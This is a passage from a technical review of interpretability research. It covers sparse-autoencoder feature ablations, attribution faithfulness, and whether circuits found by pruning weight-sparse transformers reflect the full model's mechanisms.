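| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 95.5% |

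The drop was significant in 178 of 208 layers. Cho and colleagues call this causal necessity, which is too strong a term if it suggests that the model fails without the feature. In Llama, the drop was significant in almost every layer, yet the token nearly always kept its rank. The logit is also an odd measure for many of these features. An early feature for "cat" is usually active just after the model has read "cat", and the logit at that position scores "cat" as the next word, which is rarely the right answer.

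The effects grew with depth. For GemmaScope features in Gemma-2-2B, the average drop was 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last quarter, which lowers the token's odds by about 2% and 23%, respectively. But removing early features disrupted later layers more, with a total effect 4 to 16 times as large as that of removing late features. Much of this difference may arise because the total for early features covers more layers, since a layer in the first quarter of a 26-layer model has about seven times as many layers after it as one in the last quarter.

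Suppressing a late-layer feature that points towards a token's output vector will lower that token's logit almost automatically. Cho and colleagues checked for this by comparing the features they tested with others that matched token embeddings equally well, and the difference remained significant in eight of nine cases. The results also depended on the SAE. In Gemma-3-1B, the drops were significant in 9 of 26 layers with one SAE family and in 18 of 25 with another. The activation function alone doesn't explain such differences, so Cho and colleagues suspect other parts of the training recipe. A claim that a model relies on a feature should therefore name the SAE as well as the model.

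### Features that matter but don't steer

A model can depend heavily on a feature that has no consistent effect on the output. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-2-2B on four tasks whose rules or examples appear in the prompt, such as copying a sequence or translating a word. For each task and each of three SAE designs, they selected the features active on at least 90% of prompts, giving sets of 4 to 78 features. They then zeroed each set at the last position but kept the reconstruction error, using only examples that the intact model had answered correctly.

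Removing a small set of features lowered accuracy in all 12 cases, by between 4.3 and 82.1 percentage points. Each drop was larger than the average drop from removing one of 20 random sets matched for frequency and strength. In the best example, removing nine features from a TopK SAE lowered accuracy on a word-classification task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing the random sets left it at 93.6%. The model clearly relies on each set as a whole, but Hoang and colleagues note that this doesn't show that every feature in a set is necessary.

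They then removed one feature at a time in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in the logits. If $\Delta_i$ is the change in context $i$, the average agreement over $n$ contexts is

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i\neq k} \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_k).$$

A value near 1 means that removing the feature always moves the output in the same direction. Of the 239 selections across tasks and designs, three met the criteria for a single direction. Among features for the country a city belongs to, 25 of 10,632 did. Such low counts make sense for copying, since a feature that helps to copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to raise different logits, but they are more surprising for facts about countries.

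This rarity depends partly on the classification rules. Of the 239 selections, 159 fitted none of the categories, so they are not positive evidence of a scattered effect either. Hoang and colleagues also inferred the limits of steering from removing features and did not test adding them. But the evidence supports the main point well. A large drop in accuracy after ablating a feature does not guarantee that turning the same feature up will push the output in a predictable direction.

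### Do the effects add up?

Circuit methods usually rank features by their separate effects, which is only safe if those effects roughly add up. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested this on three language models and six behaviours. For each prompt they took the 16 most active features, kept or removed random subsets, and measured the output $g(S)$ for each subset $S$. They fitted the best additive model $\hat g_1$ to 256 subsets and tested it on 128 others. The SAE additivity residual is the share of the variation that the additive model misses:

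$$\mathrm{SAR}_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}_S\big[(g(S) - \hat g_1(S))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_S\big(g(S)\big)} .$$

The additive model's ranking of the subsets had an average correlation of 0.978 with the true ranking, and including pairs of features raised this to 0.996. In all 18 settings, the residual was lower for SAE features than for random rotations of the same 16 contributions. For verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median residual was 0.022 for SAE features and 0.120 for the rotations. This is one of the better results for SAEs, because the rotated versions cover the same part of the activation and differ only in how they divide it.

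Even when the residual is small, however, the effects of single ablations may not sum to the effect of ablating the features together. Suppose the output is 1 if either of two duplicate features is present and 0 if both are missing. Removing either one from the intact model changes nothing, so the separate effects sum to zero, yet removing both lowers the output by 1. The best additive model gives each feature a weight of 0.5, predicts the joint drop correctly and explains two-thirds of the variation. It can predict the drop because it was fitted to subsets in which one duplicate was already missing. A circuit search that measures features only in the intact model misses the effect of removing one duplicate when the other is already gone.

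Effects were much less additive for steering. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering features for Llama-3.1-8B and added them in 1,024 combinations while the model answered 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The additive model's rank correlation was 0.587, and including pairwise terms raised it to 0.779, which still left 39% of the variation unexplained. Adding features probably moves the model further from its usual states than removing features that are already present, so individual steering effects poorly predict the effect of a combination. Neither experiment tests completeness, because both use only 16 chosen features.

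### SHAP scores and edited sentences

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, examined whether a standard attribution method can predict the results of interventions on SAE features. SHAP divides a prediction among its inputs by averaging the effect of adding each input over all possible orders. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained probes to read the sentiment of film reviews from a 32,768-feature SAE on GPT-2 small. For a linear probe with weight $w_j$ on feature $j$, the SHAP score is

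$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - \bar x_j),$$

where $x_j$ is the feature's activation on the sentence and $\bar x_j$ is its average over reference sentences.

They made pairs of sentences in which the source of the change was known, by inserting a clause with a clear sentiment into a neutral sentence or by deleting the only sentiment word from another sentence. They then tested how well SHAP identified the features whose activations had changed. SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one with probability 0.792 for insertions and 0.520 for deletions, where guessing gives 0.5. The correlation between SHAP scores and the effects of ablating the features was 0.536 for insertions and 0.254 for deletions.

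Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. The SHAP formula may also explain part of the difference, at least in the comparison with ablation, which uses scores from the edited sentence. Suppose a feature has a weight of 1 and an average activation of 0.1. If an added clause raises its activation from 0 to 2, its score becomes 1.9. If a deleted word lowers its activation from 2 to 0, its score becomes −0.1, which is close to zero. Ablating an inactive feature has no effect either. SHAP describes the sentence it is applied to, so identifying what was deleted also requires the original sentence.

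The results on ordinary reviews were weak. Three attribution methods agreed with one another on a small neural-network probe, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. But SHAP scores correlated at only 0.28 with the size of the interventions' effect on GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful", and they didn't predict the effect's direction. Some of this gap arises because SHAP explains the probe while the interventions measure the language model, and a probe can rely on features that the model doesn't use. Xie and Al-Moubayed tested one layer of one small model, but their warning that agreement between methods doesn't establish faithfulness applies more widely.

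### Weighting features by gradient in image models

A more favourable result comes from a thesis at TU Wien. Šula (2026), in *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, starts from TransMM, which maps the important patches of an image by combining a transformer's attention weights with gradients for the predicted class. Feature-gradient attribution extends this to SAE features by projecting the gradient onto each feature's direction. By the chain rule, the projection is the derivative of the output with respect to the feature's strength:

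$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial f_j} = v_j \cdot \nabla_x\, y .$$

A feature's contribution is its activation multiplied by its influence, so patches can gain weight when they contain features that are both active and influential.

Šula reports gains over TransMM of 10.5% to 34.8% on SaCo, 9.7% to 43.0% on faithfulness correlation and 1.8% to 10.8% on pixel flipping. No measure got worse on any dataset. The gains were statistically significant on all three measures for one dataset and on two of the three for the others.

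All three are input-perturbation scores. SaCo checks whether groups of pixels with higher scores affect the prediction more when altered, faithfulness correlation relates the scores of altered pixels to the change in output, and pixel flipping is a deletion test. They are good evidence that the maps rank patches better, but they don't test whether the network relies on the SAE features used to make the maps. The improvement might not require meaningful features. Summing activation times gradient over all features gives the ordinary activation-times-gradient score of the SAE's reconstruction, apart from the constant term, regardless of how the SAE divides the reconstruction into features. A random dictionary of the kind Korznikov and colleagues used would show how much of the gain depends on the learned features, and ablating the most heavily weighted features inside the transformer would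 directly test whether the network relies on them.

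## Small circuits in language models trained with sparse weights

Pruning a finished vision transformer did not make its circuits smaller, perhaps because dense training had already organised the computation. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead held most weights in small language models at zero during training, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. For simple tasks, these models contain circuits that a person can draw in full. A replication in 2026 also found small, readable circuits, but some of them computed the right answer differently from the full model.

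### Training with most weights at zero

At each training step, the optimiser updates every weight as usual. The training code then keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero:

$$W \leftarrow \mathrm{Top}_k\,(W + \Delta W).$$

The share of weights kept falls gradually over the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The optimiser still computes gradients for the zeroed weights, so a removed connection can return.

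A neuron with only a few connections can read from only a few channels of the residual stream, while a neuron in an ordinary transformer can read from all of them. Sparse weights therefore make the model less able to spread one concept over many channels.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Among models with the same total number of weights, sparser ones had smaller circuits but predicted text less well. Widening a model without adding nonzero weights made its circuits smaller and its predictions better. Gao and colleagues have not yet managed to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

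### A learned mask for each task

Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code and wrote 20 two-answer tasks, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quote. In their circuits, a node is a neuron, an attention channel, or one channel's input to or output from a layer. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes, so a neuron that reads one channel and writes to one channel makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

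To find a circuit, they learn an on–off mask over the nodes, much as Zhang's search for class circuits does. Node $i$ stays if its adjustable number $\tau_i$ is positive and otherwise takes its average value over the training text. Unlike Zhang's search, theirs rewards correct answers on the task:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{task}} + c \cdot \#\{i : \tau_i > 0\} .$$

The first term is the loss on the task, and the second is a penalty of $c$ for every node kept. An on–off switch has no useful gradient, so the backward pass uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead. The same mask applies to every prompt and every token.

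After the search, the researchers keep just enough nodes to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.86 for the right answer. They also rescale and shift the pruned network's final scores, though they say they aren't sure this is principled.

At equal pretraining loss, the sparse model's circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's. Part of this gap comes from counting edges rather than nodes. If ten channels feed ten neurons, a dense network has 100 edges between them, while a sparse network with the same nodes may have ten. A diagram with ten edges is much easier to read, but it may include just as many nodes.

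### Closing strings and counting brackets

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works in three steps:

1. The first feed-forward layer produces two signals. One is positive on any opening quote. The other is positive on a double quote and negative on a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the "any quote" signal to find the opening quote, and copies the other signal from there to the end of the string.
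3. The sign of the copied signal determines which closing quote the model predicts.

The circuit uses nine of the 41 edges connected to the two neurons and two attention channels at its centre. The other edges presumably matter on other text.

A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal $v_t$ over the $n$ tokens so far:

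$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} v_t .$$

A later head predicts two brackets if $d$ exceeds a threshold. An average is a poor way to count because it shrinks as the text gets longer. If $v_t$ is 1 at each of two open brackets and 0 elsewhere, $d$ is 0.1 after 20 tokens and 0.025 after 80. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists correctly, and it did. They also predicted that unmatched brackets in an earlier code comment would make the model close a flat list with two brackets, and they did.

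These predictions are the paper's best evidence of mechanistic faithfulness. They concern the unpruned model's behavior on inputs that the search did not use, and no one could have made them from the circuit's low loss alone. The long-list failure also appeared in dense models of similar ability.

The more general checks are weaker. The search optimises for sufficiency, so a good sufficiency score is unsurprising. To test necessity, Gao and colleagues ablated the circuit's few nodes and left everything else in place, which severely damaged performance on the tasks. This shows that the model relies on those nodes, but not that they do the same job in the full model as in the pruned one.

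Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect test. A stricter method, causal scrubbing, requires among other things that replacing a discarded node's value with its value on any other input does not harm the result. In early experiments, they found this requirement much harder to satisfy. They defend mean ablation by arguing that unusual activations should hurt performance much more often than they help. That argument is reasonable for an ablation chosen at random, but their search compares many masks and keeps the ones that help, so it may select the less common cases where unusual activations improve performance.

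### Four tests of the pruned circuits

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The three tasks were choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names, and choosing between a full stop and a question mark. Drori measured circuit size by counting nodes instead of edges. At a given loss, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on both pronoun tasks. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The main result therefore mostly holds without the advantage that counting edges gives sparse models.

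Drori then tested whether the circuits were faithful to the models. The first test ran the search on a nonsense task, in which "when rita went to the woods," continues with "when" and the same sentence about Leo continues with "is". The search found a circuit with about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. This difference is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still a small circuit for a task the model doesn't perform.

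The search could find a circuit for the nonsense task because the task loss doesn't measure agreement with the full model, as with Zhang's swapped labels. Training the mask to match the model's own outputs would prevent this, but it wouldn't fix the problems in Drori's other tests.

The second test looked at attention. In the full model, one head attends strongly from the last token to the name. In the pruned model, the same head attends equally to every token. The head's output is a weighted sum,

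$$o = \sum_t \alpha_t v_t ,$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the attention to token $t$ and $v_t$ is the value read there. The search had kept only value channels that are close to zero everywhere except on names, so even equal weights move only the name's information. The circuit leaves out how the full model finds the name.

The third test compared the activations of individual nodes before and after pruning. In the full model, one node in the two-name task was positive on male names and near zero on female names. After pruning, it was near zero on male names and negative on female names. Suppose the node adds two inputs, one that is −1 on female names and 0 on male names, and one that is 1 on every name. Pruning the second input would produce this shift.

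| | Male name | Female name |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, both inputs | 1 | 0 |
| Second input set to zero | 0 | −1 |

This case is fairly mild, because the difference between male and female names stays the same. Drori's other two examples are more serious. One node in a pruned circuit detects the gender of the first name and promotes the matching pronoun, but in the full model its activation at the last token doesn't depend on the first name. Another node separates questions from statements only after pruning. Someone who labelled these nodes from the pruned network would give clear but incorrect descriptions of what they do in the full model.

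The last test used new prompts. The pruning data for the two-name task always paired names of opposite genders, so two rules fit the data equally well.

| Prompt | Match the first name | Opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|
| "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" | him | him |
| "when leo went to the shop, alex urged" | him | her |

On same-gender prompts like the second, the full model gave the correct pronoun a mean probability of 0.81, compared with 0.89 on opposite-gender prompts, so it must mostly match the pronoun to the first name. Drori ran the search 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the 77 resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun near-zero probability on same-gender prompts, so they followed the wrong rule.

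Adding same-gender prompts to the pruning data would probably remove this particular error. But the experimenter has to think of the ambiguity first, and circuits are attractive because they might reveal a rule nobody had thought of. Another problem is that different runs of the same search, with the same settings, produced circuits that contradict each other. Khakzar and colleagues had found similar disagreement among pruned pathways in image networks.

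### How normalisation enlarges a weak signal

Drori traced part of the problem to LayerNorm, which amplifies whatever survives pruning, the effect that Zhang's clamp limits in vision transformers. Ignoring constants, let $c$ be the part of the final activation that favours the right answer and $r$ the size of everything else. After normalisation, the useful part is

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{c^2 + r^2}} .$$

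Suppose 50 nodes each add 0.1 to $c$, so that $c = 5$, and that $r = 12$. The result is $5/13 \approx 0.38$. If we keep only one of the 50 nodes and discard enough of everything else that $r$ falls to 0.24, the result is $0.1/0.26 \approx 0.38$. Because the result is the same, a node that supplied 2% of the signal in the full model now seems to supply all of it.

Freezing the normalisation prevents this. The experimenter runs the full model, records the number that each LayerNorm divides by, and reuses those numbers in the pruned model. In the example, the single node would then give $0.1/13$, or less than 0.01. In Drori's experiments, freezing led to much larger circuits at the same loss, as this account predicts.

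However, freezing LayerNorm didn't reliably make the circuits more faithful. It improved their answers on same-gender prompts in a model with 3,072 residual channels but made them worse in one with 1,024. Drori tuned the search once per model and task and reused the settings for all 100 runs, so lucky or unlucky settings may explain the difference. The original method can also amplify a weak preference by rescaling the final scores, even if every LayerNorm is frozen.

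### Discarded parts whose effects cancel

One commenter on Drori's post, who works on a related method, proposes a more general mechanism. The search chooses which nodes to ablate as well as which to keep. In a large network, it can discard nodes that each have a large effect but cancel one another, as the first two units did in the earlier three-unit example. Twenty discarded nodes already form about a million subsets, so there are many combinations for the search to select from. It could also discard one node of a cancelling pair and keep the other, which would give the remaining node a role it doesn't have in the full model.

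The commenter's remedy is to stop ablating all the discarded nodes at once. Let $D$ be the set of discarded nodes and $\mathcal L(T)$ the loss when the experimenter ablates only the subset $T$ of $D$. There are then three tests:

$$\text{full: } \mathcal L(D), \qquad \text{random: } \mathbb E_{T \subseteq D}\,\mathcal L(T), \qquad \text{adversarial: } \max_{T \subseteq D}\,\mathcal L(T).$$

In the three-unit example, ablating only one of the two cancelling units changes the output sharply, so the adversarial test rejects the circuit until it includes both. The test also detects amplification by LayerNorm without freezing anything. In the numerical example, leaving the discarded nodes in place keeps $r$ near 12, so the single node's weak signal stays weak.

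Unlike the completeness criterion that Wang and colleagues used for GPT-2, this test removes subsets of units from outside the circuit, where the cancelling units were hidden. But an adversary with too much freedom can also break a faithful circuit, by finding a combination of small, irrelevant effects that happens to hurt performance on one input. The commenter's group therefore makes the adversary choose one subset for a whole batch of inputs.

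Parameter decomposition writes a network's weights as a sum of simple components. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) looks for components that the network uses sparsely, and trains with random ablations. A later method from Goodfire uses adversarial ablations instead. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a post about that method, reports that adversarial ablation seemed important for identifying which components really affected the output. The researchers think this casts some doubt on the subnetworks that other methods have found.

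### What the remedies cost

| Change to the search | Effect on circuit size |
|---|---|
| Mean ablation instead of zero | About 100 nodes instead of about 10 for matching a pronoun to a name |
| Frozen normalisation | Much larger at the same loss |
| Random ablation | No published figure for these tasks |
| Adversarial ablation | At least as large as with full ablation |

The last row follows from the definition. The adversary may choose to ablate everything outside the circuit, so any circuit that passes the adversarial test also passes the ordinary one. The smallest circuit that passes the adversarial test therefore can't be smaller than the smallest that passes the ordinary test. The most useful number missing from this debate is how much larger it would be in a weight-sparse model. If the circuits grew to hundreds of nodes in both dense and sparse models, much of the apparent benefit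 of sparse training would disappear.

Drori's four tests don't show that the published circuits for Python code have the same faults, because the two studies used different ablation methods. Gao and colleagues used mean ablation. Drori switched to zero ablation early on because it gave smaller circuits, and later acknowledged that mean ablation might have been more faithful. Gao and colleagues also spent about a day checking each of the three circuits they describe, partly by intervening on nodes by hand.

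Drori concludes only that the pruning algorithm is flawed, and makes no judgement on whether sparse training is promising. This is fair, because the experiments show that the search can return a false circuit, not that the model lacks a small true one. A listener's notes on a talk by Leo Gao, first author of the sparse-training paper, describe pruning as not the important part of the paper. That may be true of the training method, but the claim that sparse models have smaller circuits, including the 16-fold figure, depends entirely on pruning. Drori proposes repeating the comparison between sparse and dense models with a more faithful search.

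Gao and colleagues don't appear to have published a full reply. One commenter on Drori's post calls the demonstration that nodes change their behaviour "very crisp", but is surprised by the zero-ablation result because they have generally found that mean ablation gives smaller circuits. Nobody in the discussion explains the disagreement.

Choosing a better score is also hard. Drori ranked nodes by how much the loss rose when each was ablated alone, then checked how many of the top 20 each circuit included. Every circuit scored poorly, but many of the missing nodes were active on almost all inputs and had no clear meaning. Drori suspects that they merely keep activations in their usual range. A circuit without these nodes is incomplete, though perhaps not in a way that matters to a reader.

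### The ablation is part of the claim

The same difficulty affects circuits in ordinary models. Miller and colleagues list six choices that define an ablation: how finely to divide the network, whether to ablate nodes or connections, what value to substitute, at which tokens to substitute it, whether to remove a signal or restore it, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on the rest of the network. They compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

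These choices can change what the score measures. Wang and colleagues described their GPT-2 circuit as a set of specific connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. Two heads in the circuit could therefore still pass information through a connection that isn't in the circuit. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the score changed considerably. They conclude that a faithfulness score reflects the experimenter's method as well as the circuit.

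Whether an ablation shows an effect can depend on the substitute value. *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this*, a forum post, reports that one attention head looked like the sole driver of an SAE feature when it was set to zero, but not under mean ablation. A second feature fell by about 30% under both methods, which is much better evidence that the head affects it.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes replacing each discarded component with the constant that gives the lowest expected loss. This avoids attributing to a component damage that was caused by an odd replacement value, and it produces smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier methods. However, the constants are also extra parameters fitted to the task. Given Drori's results, a smaller circuit with lower loss is not enough to show that the method has found a more faithful one.

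### From sparse models back to dense ones

A circuit in a weight-sparse model explains that model, but nearly everyone uses dense models. In a first attempt to connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", small maps that translate its activations into a dense model's and back. When they changed the sparse model's quote-type signal from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. A similar edit for a different task had a weaker effect. These results show that the translated direction can steer the dense model, but they don't yet establish that the dense model computes its answer in the same steps.

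Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from the dense model instead. They approximate each weight matrix $W$ by a product of two sparse matrices, so that an input $h$ gives

$$hW \approx hAB = \sum_i (h A_{:,i})\, B_{i,:} .$$

Each term is a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Fitting adjusts $A$ and $B$ to reproduce the layer's outputs on a sample of text, while keeping the number of nonzero entries in them fixed. To find a circuit, Yan and colleagues rank the units by a first-order estimate of their effect on the task, keep the top $k$ and set the others to their averages.

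Ranking is less prone to the faults that Drori found, because it doesn't search for combinations that lower the loss. Drori expects attribution graphs to be more faithful for a similar reason. However, when Gao and colleagues selected by attribution, they got much larger circuits than with the learned mask. The mask's circuits may be smaller partly because it selects better and partly because it exploits cancellation and normalisation, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

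Yan and colleagues measure sufficiency as the circuit's average margin between right and wrong answers, divided by the unpruned model's margin. They measure necessity as the drop in that margin when they ablate the circuit. Their circuits needed fewer edges than transcoder circuits to reach the same scores when they replaced one matrix at a time in models with up to 27 billion parameters. On GPT-2, this stayed true when they repeated the test with zero ablation. But their sufficiency score, unlike the one defined earlier, doesn't subtract the margin of an empty circuit. Because only one matrix is altered, the rest of the model may still do most of the task, so a circuit can score well while contributing little.

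In the harder test, Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 small. The approximation errors added up, and they had to train the remaining entries further, which lowered the loss from 3.90 to 3.44. A model trained with sparse weights from the start, with the same number of nonzero weights, had a loss of 3.45. Their method used about 21 million tokens of text, compared with 2.9 billion for sparse training.

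The circuits from the two models were about equally good on two tasks. On the other two, completing a code description and the name task from GPT-2, ablating the sparse-trained model's circuit had almost no effect or improved the margin, so those circuits were not necessary in the ordinary sense.

This result is a reason for caution about circuits in sparse-trained models, but it doesn't test the original ones. The comparison model had about 68% of its weights at zero, rather than 99.9%, and no limit on its activations. Yan and colleagues also selected its circuits by ranking. A model that was already poor at a task would also show almost no drop. Further training changed the factorised model, so its circuits explain a modified version of GPT-2 small rather than GPT-2 small itself.

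### Whether the true mechanism has to be small

All of these methods look for a small set of parts, but a model may use many parts for a simple task. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and an accurate account of one of its answers might involve all of them. If so, a search that finds no small circuit is correct, and any small circuit that a search does return leaves something out. Researchers who favor smaller explanations will then tend to choose the less accurate one.

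The best reply comes from the theory of how a layer can carry out more computations than it has neurons. The known constructions let computations share neurons, and they work only if few computations are in use at once. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose each computation has its own random direction in a layer of $d$ neurons, and $s$ others are active with strength 1. Each of them adds interference of typical size $1/\sqrt d$ to the one being read, and the total is about

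$$\sqrt{s/d} .$$

With 1,000 neurons and 10 active computations, the interference is about 0.1, which a threshold can remove. With 1,000 active computations, the interference is about 1, as large as the signal. A model that fits in many computations this way can therefore use only a few of them at a time.

The reply succeeds for computations, but it doesn't show that few neurons or heads are involved, because these constructions spread each computation over many neurons. Fifty active computations out of 50,000 would also be too many for a short explanation, even though that is very sparse. A search for the fewest neurons or heads could produce an unfaithful explanation even in a model that meets the theory's conditions exactly.

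Parameter decomposition looks for new components instead of keeping the model's own neurons, but it too assumes that each input needs only a small fraction of those components. In the discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one participant concedes that the method would struggle to separate many circuits in one layer if every token used all of them. Gao and colleagues also allow that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. Sparse training can push a small model towards simpler mechanisms, but it can't show that a dense model has them too.
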